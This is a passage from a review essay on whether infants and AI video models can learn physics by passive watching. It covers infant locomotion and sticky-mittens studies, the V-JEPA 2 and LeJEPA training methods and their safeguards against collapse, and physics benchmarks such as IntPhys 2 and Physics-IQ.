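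Walk's result is the stronger evidence against the strong reading of the carousel experiment, because it shows that kittens can learn to see depth without walking. But it doesn't show that passive exposure is enough. A kitten that follows a toy car with its eyes is choosing what to look at, and the bored kitten, with nothing to look for, learned little from the same light. A video model doesn't have the bored kitten's problem, since its training makes it predict whatever comes next. Its problem, which Levine described with his camera at the window, is that nothing directs it away from the clouds.

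### Crawling and sticky mittens

Human babies can perceive depth well before they fear it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes how six-month-olds who could not yet crawl put out their arms to land when an adult lowered them towards the shallow side of a visual cliff. They did not put out their arms on the deep side, so they could see the difference, but they landed there happily on their bellies. Babies begin to avoid drops within two to four weeks of starting to crawl, and how often they have fallen explains little or none of the change.

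Joseph Campos and Bennett Bertenthal attribute babies' wariness of heights to how the scene streams past at the edges of vision as they move. A carried baby may face any direction, so the streaming has no regular connection with its motion. A crawling baby looks ahead, comes to rely on the streaming for balance, and feels unsteady at an edge, where the streaming nearly stops. To test this, researchers gave some babies who couldn't crawl a motorised cart that they drove with a joystick. Compared with babies who had no cart, the drivers swayed more when the side walls of a small room moved, and their hearts sped up more over the deep side of the cliff. The babies who swayed most were the ones whose hearts sped up.

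Uchiyama and colleagues assigned babies to the cart at random, which rules out the possibility that early movers were just more mature. But their comparison group did not move at all. The experiment had no human counterpart of the passive kitten, which would be a baby whom somebody else drives around in the same cart. So it shows that moving matters, but not that the baby has to steer. Some babies who had never moved on their own were also wary of heights, so there must be another way to develop that wariness.

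Babies with crawling experience also tend to be better at finding hidden objects. Anderson and colleagues report a test in which an experimenter hides a toy in one place, then in another, and makes the baby wait three seconds before searching. At eight and a half months, 76% of babies who had crawled or used a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks searched in the right place, compared with 13% of babies who could not yet move around by themselves. Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't crawl, however long they had been crawling. The researchers suggest that belly crawling is so tiring that babies have no attention left for their surroundings. If so, movement helps mainly by directing attention, as Walk believed: "the motor activity itself seems to contribute little". *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (2019)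 offers a similar explanation for the carts, which let a baby choose where to go and take little effort to control.

Amy Needham and colleagues gave babies control of objects rather than of their own position. For two weeks, parents put Velcro-covered mittens on babies of three to four months for ten minutes a day, so that the babies could pick up a toy by swiping at it. Afterwards these babies reached seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for untrained babies. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed and found weak evidence that the training improved reaching. In the study that compared mittens with watching, the share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% in the mitten group, and from 5% to 12% among babies whose parents moved the toys for them. Both shares grew to about two and a half times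 their starting level, but the mitten group started higher.

van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, then tried again with 96 Swedish infants, having published their plan in advance, and found no gain in successful reaching. *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants' Object Exploration* does report that babies trained with mittens explored objects in more complex ways two months later, for example with both hands.

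Practice with mittens had a more consistent effect on how babies understood other people. After 200 seconds of practice, three-month-olds watched somebody reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The toys then changed places. Trained babies looked longer when the person reached for the other toy than when the person reached along a new path for the same toy, which suggests that they had noticed what the person was after. Babies without the practice showed no such difference. Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward repeated the result and added a group that only watched, which did not benefit in the same way. The gain disappeared when the reaching involved unfamiliar toys. In related experiments, untrained infants already expected people to reach efficiently, though the effect was stronger after practice with mittens. Brief practice seems to have taught these babies something that they would have learned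 more slowly by watching.

### Training a model on what a child saw

Researchers can't raise a child who only watches, so some train models on video of what a child sees. Most of them use SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published the best-known of these models in *Science* in 2024. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes its training. The data were 600,285 frames matched to 37,500 things that adults said to one child. They came from about 200 hours of the child's recordings between six and 25 months, or around 3% of the child's waking time. The model learned to give a frame and the words spoken with it similar representations, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. When tested on sets of four pictures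 from the same child's life, it picked the one that matched a word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did much worse with pictures of objects on a plain white background. So it could match words to things without anyone labelling them, at least in the home where the recordings were made.

Its successors have mostly widened the data:

- *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data, and repeated the experiment separately for each of the three children. The models learned words from all of them.
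- *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) first trained a video model on 194 hours from one child, without words, and then used it to connect words with objects.
- *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained a more general model of images and language on 138 hours from all three children.
- *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) trained video models on all 472 hours and gave them tests modelled on the infant looking experiments. Its title is also its conclusion.

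The success so far has thus been in learning words, which come from other people, who tend to name what a child is looking at. But *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examined 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children and found that moments when the words closely matched the view were relatively rare. *BabyVLM-V2* discarded clips whose speech and picture another model judged too dissimilar. Babies have no such filter, so the results of *BabyVLM-V2* are weaker evidence of what a child could learn from the same stream.

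The larger problem is that a head camera records what the child turned to face, rather than whatever passes in front of them. According to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), infants bring their head and eyes into line within half a second of shifting attention, and about 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's picture. The footage also shows infants seeing the same few objects over and over. A toddler who carries one cup around all morning, for example, gets many views of that cup. This repetition may be what allows infants to generalise from so little.

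A model trained on this footage learns passively, but from views that a child chose. Its success therefore shows that those views are good training data. Training a model on the same number of hours from a fixed camera in the corner of the same living room would be a fairer test of passive exposure.

### Which version survives

Babies learn a great deal before they can do much. Experiments in which babies did not have to touch anything found that infants of two and a half months already expect objects to be solid, and that nine-month-olds can learn a new rule from six demonstrations.

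Infants learn speech sounds, and perhaps faces, from passive exposure, but it is unproven that they learn physics this way. Their earliest physical expectations, such as a sense that objects are solid, may be innate rather than learned by watching. LeCun told Fridman that whatever we don't learn as individuals, nature learned for us through evolution. That is fair, but evolution worked by trial and error on animals that moved about and sometimes fell. Later expectations may not come from passive exposure either, because babies control their own eye movements from birth and use their hands from about five months.

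The evidence still supports the view that a learner with some built-in expectations and control over where it looks can learn much about how objects behave with little or no handling of them. Acting seems to matter most for connecting what the learner sees to what it should do, as with the babies who saw the drop but weren't afraid of it. The infant studies don't fully support LeCun's programme, because a model trained on other people's video starts without a baby's expectations and can't choose where to look. More data might make up for both, since V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a thousand times as many hours of video as a two-and-a-half-month-old has been awake.

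## How a model learns to predict video

A developer who trains a model to predict video must first decide what it should output. The obvious choice, the missing pixels, works badly whenever a scene can continue in more than one way, as most scenes can.

### Two faint balls

Suppose a ball falls onto the tip of a wedge and bounces left or right with equal probability. A model sees the frames before the bounce and has to predict the frame after it. The ball is white (brightness 1) on a black background (brightness 0). Developers often score such a prediction by squared error, which is the sum, over all pixels, of the squared difference between predicted and true brightness.

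Suppose the ball fills a single pixel. A model that predicts a white ball on the left has an error of 0 half the time. The other half, its error is 2, because it shows a ball where there is none and misses the real one. Its average error is 1. A model that predicts a grey ball of brightness 0.5 on each side always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The picture with two faint balls shows something that never happens, yet its error is half that of the best sharp picture. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is always the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging several different sharp pictures gives a blurred one.

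Changing the error measure doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from predicting a single frame when several futures are possible. Absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, favours the median instead of the average. If the ball could bounce in three equally likely directions, each landing place would be empty two times out of three. The median brightness would be 0 everywhere, and the best prediction would be a frame with no ball.

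One remedy is to train a generator that samples from the possible futures. About half its clips then show a sharp ball on the left, and the rest show one on the right. To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real footage and train a network to remove it, given the earlier frames. The network makes a new clip by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps, and different noise leads to a different future. An autoregressive model works more like a language model. It represents video as tokens from a fixed list, outputs a probability for each possible next token, draws one, and continues from there. Developers can construct this list from small pieces of video, though this loses some detail, so LeCun's objection that video has no finite list of next frames doesn't rule out the approach.

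The other remedy is to predict a representation of the missing part. A representation of the frame after the bounce might record that a ball is in the air but not which side it went to, so there is only one right answer. LeCun's JEPA models use this approach. The risk is that the representation can leave out information that a task needs, such as the ball's side when the task is to catch it.

### Filling in hidden patches

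The training steps below are from V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the best-documented video model of this kind. The details of the hiding step come from the paper on its predecessor, V-JEPA, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024).

1. The program cuts a clip into patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, so a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 patches.
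2. It hides about 90% of them, leaving roughly 200. It does this by drawing rectangles, some small and some large, and hiding the same areas in every frame.
3. An encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers. The largest encoder has about 1 billion parameters and produces 1,408 numbers per patch.
4. A much smaller network, the predictor, receives these lists together with a placeholder for each hidden patch that marks its position. It outputs a predicted list for each one.
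5. A second copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and computes the lists that the predictor should have produced.
6. The program measures the difference and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training looks for

minimise over θ, φ, Δ: ‖ P(E(x; θ), Δ; φ) − sg( E(y; θ̄) ) ‖₁

- x is the clip with most patches missing, and y is the complete clip.
- E is the encoder, with adjustable parameters θ.
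- P is the predictor, with adjustable parameters φ.
- Δ stands for the placeholders, whose values the model also learns.
- θ̄ is a running average of θ, so E(y; θ̄) is a slow-moving copy of the encoder. After each step, θ̄ becomes mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, where m is just below 1. If m were 0.999, the copy would move a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder each time.
- sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the copy's output as fixed and never adjusts anything to make it easier to predict.
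- ‖ · ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, which counts only the hidden patches.

Hiding the same areas in every frame stops the model from copying a hidden patch from the next frame. But it also leaves the other patches visible from the first frame to the last, so V-JEPA 2 learns to work out what is happening in one part of the picture from what is happening in another part during the same few seconds. This phase of training doesn't require it to predict what comes next.

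### Collapse and how to prevent it

Without its safeguards, the JEPA objective has an easy but useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder produces the same list of numbers for every patch of every video. The predictor can then produce that list too, and the error is zero. This is possible because the targets depend on the network being trained. Pixel prediction can't fail in this way because the pixels are fixed.

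V-JEPA 2 uses a stop-gradient and an averaged copy of its encoder to avoid learning the same representation for every video. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the error by moving the targets towards the predictions, most easily by making all the representations alike. The stop-gradient ensures that only the predictions move to reduce the error. The averaged copy makes the targets change slowly, which gives the predictor time to adjust.

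Bardes and colleagues adapt an argument from earlier work on images to explain why this should help. If the predictor is always as good as it can be, its output is the median of the target given the encoder's output, and the remaining error is the target's typical distance from that median. Since the targets are fixed, the encoder can reduce this error only by passing on more information about the clip, so training pushes it away from collapse. The argument depends on the predictor staying close to its best, and it is a hypothesis that the averaged copy ensures this. The formula doesn't exclude a constant encoder, which still has an error of zero, but in practice training doesn't produce one.

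Predicting the median also brings back the problem of the bouncing ball. If the representation records which side the ball bounces to, the predictor must output one list of numbers for two possible outcomes, and its best prediction may match neither. *VJEPA* (2026), whose V stands for "variational", has the model predict a probability distribution over representations instead.

LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA papers, is dissatisfied with these safeguards. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing them to a game of Whac-A-Mole and call the resulting training brittle. When earlier researchers removed the predictor and the averaged copy from image models of this type, the models collapsed and performed no better than chance. The training error is also a poor guide to quality, and it may not fall steadily while the model improves. Developers therefore have to keep checking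 progress on labelled tests, although the method is meant to do without labels.

LeJEPA drops the stop-gradient and the averaged copy, and adds a second term to the loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the representations in a batch of examples are from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which is a round cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts all the points in one place, which is very far from a round cloud. The weight λ is the only setting a developer has to choose, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend 0.05.

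Comparing clouds in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the program looks at their shadows. It picks random directions, projects the points onto each, and tests whether the resulting numbers follow a bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a cloud whose shadows all match those of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian. The program draws new directions at every step, so a few hundred at a time are enough. For a direction a, a batch of n examples and representations zⱼ, the test is

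T(a) = ∫ | (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i t a·zⱼ) − exp(−t²/2) |² exp(−t²/2) dt

The average over j describes the projection by its frequencies t, and exp(−t²/2) describes a standard bell curve in the same way. T is close to 0 for a large Gaussian batch. For a collapsed batch, T is at least 0.41 in every direction, so a model with a constant output can't have a low loss.

The method uses a Gaussian rather than some other spread-out shape because nobody knows during training what people will later use the encoder for. If the cloud is long in some directions and flat in others, a simple classifier trained on it will be less reliable at tasks that depend on a flat direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for the simple classifiers they consider and a fixed total spread, the round Gaussian gives the smallest worst-case error. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*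 that the method can also recover the world's hidden variables, under strong assumptions about them.

In experiments on images rather than video, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, with only a linear classifier trained on top of the encoder. Ranking models by their training loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by labelled tests, with a rank correlation of about 85%, or almost 99% after a correction for λ.

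Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, applied the method to video. Their program takes a 16-frame clip, makes several small crops of it with altered colours, and randomly drops 95% of the patches. A single encoder learns to give the crops the same representation as the full picture. For a mid-sized encoder, this took 4.8 billion billion arithmetic operations, compared with 36.4 billion billion for V-JEPA 2, and the two scored within a point of each other on ImageNet. Dropping patches reduced the computation and also raised the encoder's ImageNet score, from 33.9% when it processed every patch to 47.6% when it processed one in twenty. However, LeVJEPA is even further from forecasting than V-JEPA 2, because all the crops cover the same seconds of video and the encoder learns only to match views of one clip.

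### What scale bought

Assran and colleagues measured the value of scale by averaging each encoder's accuracy over six classification tests. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it with labelled examples, so the scores reflect how much useful information the encoder had already extracted. Their starting model, which had 300 million parameters and was trained on 2 million videos, scored 84.2%.

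| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 22 million training samples instead of 2 million | 1.0 |
| 1 billion parameters instead of 300 million | 1.5 |
| 252,000 training steps instead of 90,000 | 0.8 |
| Sharper and longer clips | about 0.7 |

The total gain of 4.0 points raised the average to 88.2% and removed about a quarter of the errors. Using eleven times as much data contributed only a quarter of that gain. The extra data also improved recognition of objects and scenes more than recognition of motion, where one would expect video to matter most. This adds to the doubt about LeCun's byte count.

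V-JEPA 2 was strongest on motion. Something-Something v2 is a collection of short clips of people handling objects, with labels such as "moving something up" and "moving something down", which a single frame can't distinguish. V-JEPA 2 classified 77.3% of these clips correctly when given long, sharp versions of them. Assran and colleagues compared it with other encoders on shorter, less sharp clips, where it reached 75.3%. InternVideo2, which learned from video with text, reached 69.7%, and DINOv2, a leading encoder trained on still images, reached 50.7%. On ImageNet, V-JEPA 2's 84.6% under the same procedure was slightly below DINOv2's 86.1%. The encoders had learned from different data, so training method alone may not explain these differences. Kuhn and colleagues showed more cleanly that learning from video teaches a model about motion. They trained one encoder on clips and a DINOv2 model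 on single frames of the same videos, with equal computation. The encoder trained on clips scored 30.4% on Something-Something v2 and the one trained on frames scored 16.9%, though the latter was ahead on ImageNet by about three points.

Epic-Kitchens-100 is closer to forecasting. It contains 100 hours of video from cameras that people wore while cooking in 45 kitchens, and the task is to name an action one second before it starts, choosing from 3,568 possibilities. Several actions are often plausible, so a model may make five guesses. The score, recall-at-5, is the share of cases in which one guess is right, averaged over the types of action. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7. The previous best model, PlausiVL, scored 27.6 with about eight times as many parameters. In one example, somebody was rinsing a sponge, and V-JEPA 2 correctly ranked "wash sink" as the most likely next action.

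For this test, Assran and colleagues gave the predictor a placeholder for a frame one second ahead, and trained a small network to name actions from the outputs of the predictor and the encoder. A model that had learned to fill in missing parts of a video could therefore help with forecasting, at least over a second. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead. The score also leaves most of the task unsolved, and it measures knowledge of what cooks tend to do next, which is an association in Pearl's sense.

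### People chose the footage

Assran and colleagues assembled the 22 million samples from four collections of video and a million still photographs, each repeated 16 times to make a motionless clip. They then tuned by hand how often the model would see each source. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed the mixture for the successor model. The last column gives shares of the video clips only.

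| Source | Samples | Hours | Share for V-JEPA 2 | Share for V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 168,000 | 168 | 5.6% | 17% |
| Kinetics (human actions) | 733,000 | 614 | 18.8% | 1% |
| HowTo100M (tutorials) | 1.1 million | 134,000 | 31.8% | 10% |
| YT-Temporal-1B (general YouTube) | 19 million | 1.6 million | 18.8% | 72% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 million | none | 25% | replaced by 142 million other images |

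General YouTube video makes up over 90% of V-JEPA 2's million hours of training video, but less than a fifth of the video sampled during training. Training sampled a given Something-Something clip about 34 times as often as a given YouTube clip.

Assran and colleagues also filtered the YouTube videos. They cut the videos into scenes, computed a representation of each scene, and kept the scenes that resembled the training videos of Kinetics, Something-Something v2, COIN and Epic-Kitchens. They later used all four datasets to score the model. They left the test videos out of this comparison, so the model had not seen them, but they had chosen the YouTube scenes to resemble the datasets used for testing.

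In a comparison of two models trained only on YouTube video, this selection raised the score by 1.4 points. That is more than the 1.0 point gained by multiplying the data by eleven, although the two experiments used different collections. The gain was modest, and the model trained on unselected video was already good, so the selection can't explain most of what the model learned.

V-JEPA 2 remains an observational learner, since nothing it did affected what it saw. But even uncurated YouTube video reflects human choices, because somebody pointed a camera at something worth filming, probably kept it in the frame, and decided to upload the result. The infants with head cameras also selected much of what was recorded, by turning towards what interested them, whereas Levine's camera at the window recorded without any such selection. The results for V-JEPA 2 show how much a model can learn from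 footage that other agents have selected, but not how well it would do with footage that nobody had. Engineers who adjust the training mixture and look at the scores are also doing by hand the job that Dupoux and colleagues would give to System M.

The exact form of the loss can strongly affect what a model learns. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, was poor at representing which things are where in a picture. Mur-Labadia and colleagues traced this to the loss, which covers only the hidden patches and so doesn't train the encoder to describe the visible ones accurately. When they extended the loss to the visible patches, a score for labelling every region of an image rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several depths inside the encoder brought accuracy back to 72.1% and raised the labelling score to 38.6.

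With far more images, sharper clips and 2 billion parameters, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8 on Epic-Kitchens, which tests action anticipation. V-JEPA 2, with half the parameters, had scored only slightly lower, at 77.3% and 39.7. With 1 billion parameters, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 38.4 on Epic-Kitchens, slightly worse than V-JEPA 2. The new method mainly taught the encoder more about the layout of a scene, and the gain in anticipation came with the larger network.

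### The case for predicting pixels

Supporters of generative models have good answers to much of LeCun's criticism. Pixels are a fixed target, so a generator needs no safeguard against collapse, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge for models that reconstruct their input. A generator that samples can also show both outcomes for the bouncing ball in the right proportions, while V-JEPA 2 can make only one prediction. Anyone can watch a generated clip and notice that a ball has vanished in mid-air, but a JEPA's error is a distance between lists of numbers, which a person can't inspect in the same way.

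Blurring also matters less when the aim is to learn a representation. VideoMAEv2 is trained to fill in hidden pixels, but its users can discard the decoder, which draws the picture, and keep the encoder. If the encoder has learned to track the ball up to the bounce, it doesn't matter that the output shows two faint balls.

The direct comparisons give representation prediction a moderate advantage, mostly on tasks that depend on appearance. Bardes and colleagues trained the same network on the same videos twice, once to predict pixels and once to predict representations. Predicting representations scored higher on Kinetics, where the objects in view often reveal the action (73.7% to 68.6%), and on ImageNet (74.8% to 73.3%). On Something-Something v2, which tests motion, the scores were 66.2% to 66.0%. When they kept training the whole network on Kinetics instead of freezing it, the gap nearly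 disappeared, at 85.6% to 85.4%.

Kuhn and colleagues later gave three methods the same videos and the same amount of computation:

| Method | What it learns to match | ImageNet | Kinetics | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Hidden pixels | 53.4% | 37.4% | 43.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations of hidden patches | 51.6% | 40.7% | 42.5% |
| LeVJEPA | Representations of other views | 61.0% | 44.6% | 40.4% |

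The pixel predictor is best at motion, though only by about a point over V-JEPA 2. These were mid-sized models trained on a small collection, and the order could change at a larger scale. LeCun argues that pixel prediction wastes effort on leaves and blades of grass. One would expect that waste to hurt most on tests of motion, but these results show no sign of it.

The two approaches have also become more similar, because many generators no longer predict raw pixels. The version of Nvidia's Cosmos that Assran and colleagues used, trained on 20 million hours of video, runs diffusion on a compressed code and converts the result back into frames. The main difference is that a generator's code must contain enough to redraw the frame, whereas a JEPA's representation may leave out anything that is hard to predict. The JEPA therefore takes less compute to run, and Assran and colleagues found it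 much faster for planning a robot's movements. But it is also more likely than a generator to discard something a later task needs.

OpenAI's video generator Sora set off a debate about whether such systems count as world models, as *World Models* recounts. Scores for classifying actions can't settle that debate, because a model can learn to recognise "moving something up" without learning that the object will fall when the hand lets go.

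## What video models know about physics

To test whether a video model has learned how objects behave, researchers borrowed a method from the infant looking studies. They run the model on a possible event and an impossible one, and check which it predicts worse.

### Surprise as prediction error

Psychologists call the method violation of expectation. For a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA. The model encodes some frames of a clip and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The program then compares the prediction with what the encoder produces from the real frames:

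surprise = ‖ P(E(past frames)) − E(next frames) ‖₁

E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Moving along the clip gives a surprise value for each moment. The clips come in pairs that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but reappears in only one. The model, which gets no training for this test, passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing scores 50%.

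V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple synthetic scenes, in 66% of pairs from GRASP and in 62% from InfLevel-lab. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and asked two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to name the impossible clip. These three models did only slightly better than networks with random weights. All the results are best cases, because the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave each model its highest score.

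The scores for single properties come from a smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos. A dash means that there is no result.

| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 86% | 71% | 72% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | 86% | 65% | – |
| Objects keep their shape | 84% | – | – |
| Unsupported objects fall | – | 98% | – |
| Gravity | – | 75% | no better than untrained |
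| Inertia | – | 62% | – |
| Objects keep their colour | – | no better than untrained | – |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | – | no better than untrained | no better than untrained |
| Collisions | – | no better than untrained | – |

Apart from colour, the clearest failures involve interactions between two objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that these interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that the three- to four-second clips V-JEPA processes are too short. They also say that an agent may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact, which is a notable concession because LeCun co-wrote the paper.

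The paper concludes that a learner doesn't need innate knowledge of objects to understand intuitive physics. The table only partly supports this. Baillargeon considers two principles probably innate, continuity and solidity, and V-JEPA learned only continuity from video.

The amount of video mattered less than the kind. A model trained on only 128 hours of tutorials, though it went through them many times, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained on Something-Something, a collection of videos of hands moving objects. Garrido and colleagues proposed training on video of what infants see, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* later did so.

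### Harder scenes

Later models have not steadily improved on these tests. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), a V-JEPA 2 model scored 97% on IntPhys and 53% on GRASP, while a larger one trained on the same videos scored 89% and 65%.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a later, harder test of 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. Its scenes come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes direction. Rolling straight on is possible on the clear path and impossible on the blocked one, so a model can't pass by preferring one movement. Three people rated each video, and the majority rating counted.

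| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA was nearly perfect on the older test but did little better than guessing on the newer one, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from about a dozen settings. Cosmos, a video generator, also did well on the older test, so a model can pass it without predicting learned representations.

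The models may fail partly because of limited memory. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in older tests, and a model that handles 16 frames at a time can lose track of a hidden ball however much physics it has learned. This limitation would still matter in practice, because a robot has to remember objects it can't see.

In 2026, researchers instead tested whether the information is present in a model's representations. They froze the model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible clips from impossible ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe scores of about 55% to 68% across the models it tested, with video generators doing about as well as encoders such as V-JEPA 2. The probes learn from labelled examples, so even 68% can't be counted as an improvement on the scores in the table. The table's only language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates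 from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

### What the error responds to

A high prediction error may mean that something impossible happened, or merely that the clip was hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated the two with a simulated falling ball. Below the ball was either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling:

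| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above a platform | possible | impossible |
| Above a gap | impossible | possible |

They rendered 256 versions of this scene and measured the error of a large V-JEPA 2 model. On average, the error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether a gap or a platform was underneath. Over the gap, this looks like knowledge of gravity, and the model would have passed a test that used only gaps. Over the platform, it means the error was lower when the ball passed through a solid object than when it landed on it.

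Hristov and colleagues counted a clip as impossible if its error exceeded a single threshold. This method correctly classified 81% of clips with gaps and 27% of clips with platforms, and it wrongly flagged as impossible every clip in which the ball landed normally. In another experiment, repeating one still frame often raised the error above that of the original video, although a still picture breaks no law of physics. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

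This also weakens a result for action-conditioned models. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's surprise consistently rose when an object jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two others and found that the wrong action raised the error, but so did a change of colour.

The models had still learned some physics. A probe on V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 58% accuracy, compared with 49% for VideoMAEv2. It was also 98% accurate at identifying which change had been made to a clip's appearance, so appearance was much easier to read from the model than physics.

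### Generating what happens next

A more direct test of a video generator is to compare its continuation of a clip with what really happened. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a kettlebell dropping onto a pillow, or a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, usually with a description, and generates the next five seconds.

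The Physics-IQ score compares a model's video with footage of a real experiment, measuring whether movement happens in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and how closely the pixels match. Two real takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so a score of 100% means the model's video is as close to the footage as a second take would be. The best of the first eight models tested scored 29.5%. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

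By January 2026 the best score had reached 62.0%, in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026). Its system searches among 16 candidate continuations and uses a second model's prediction error to favour the plausible ones. So prediction error can be useful for judging plausibility on average, even though it failed in the platform case.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two designers of the original Physics-IQ benchmark, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. One description left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a duck, so nobody could have known whether the ball would hit it. Correcting these faults and changing the scoring moved Wan 2.2 from first to third of six models, and P-Video from fourth to last. Removing the irrelevant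 movement lowered every model's score, Wan 2.2's the most, so some of its lead had come from something other than physics. A gap of a few points between two models on the original benchmark therefore means little.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) measures physical quantities in generated videos instead of comparing the videos with a recording. Its 40 tasks include optics, electromagnetism and surface tension. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100. The scale differs from that of Physics-IQ, but this result also shows that the generators have much to learn.

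Motamed and colleagues put a duck among the dominoes because a generator can continue an ordinary row by imitating the rows in its training data. Bingyi Kang and colleagues had shown in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) that generators trained on simulated motion failed outside the range of motion in their training data. Models trained to predict physical simulations still have this problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) found that their skill depends on the physical conditions they trained on, and that a larger model or more pretraining can strengthen the preference for familiar conditions.

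### Kepler without Newton

Real video mixes many physical laws, so a wrong prediction rarely shows which one the model hasn't learned. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because one short formula governs them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well without knowing the force that produces the ellipses. Isaac Newton later found that force, and his law also applies to falling apples and the tides.

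Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would resemble. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions as sequences of tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

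They then trained the model a little further, on a small sample of the true forces, and let it predict the rest. A model that had worked out gravity should need very few examples. Its predicted forces were poor. To find the law behind them, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including these two:

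- **True law:** F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
- **One sample:** F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- **Another sample:** F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The cosine formula doesn't contain the distance, so by that formula the Sun would pull equally hard on Mercury and Neptune if their masses were equal. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the search did not cause the failure.

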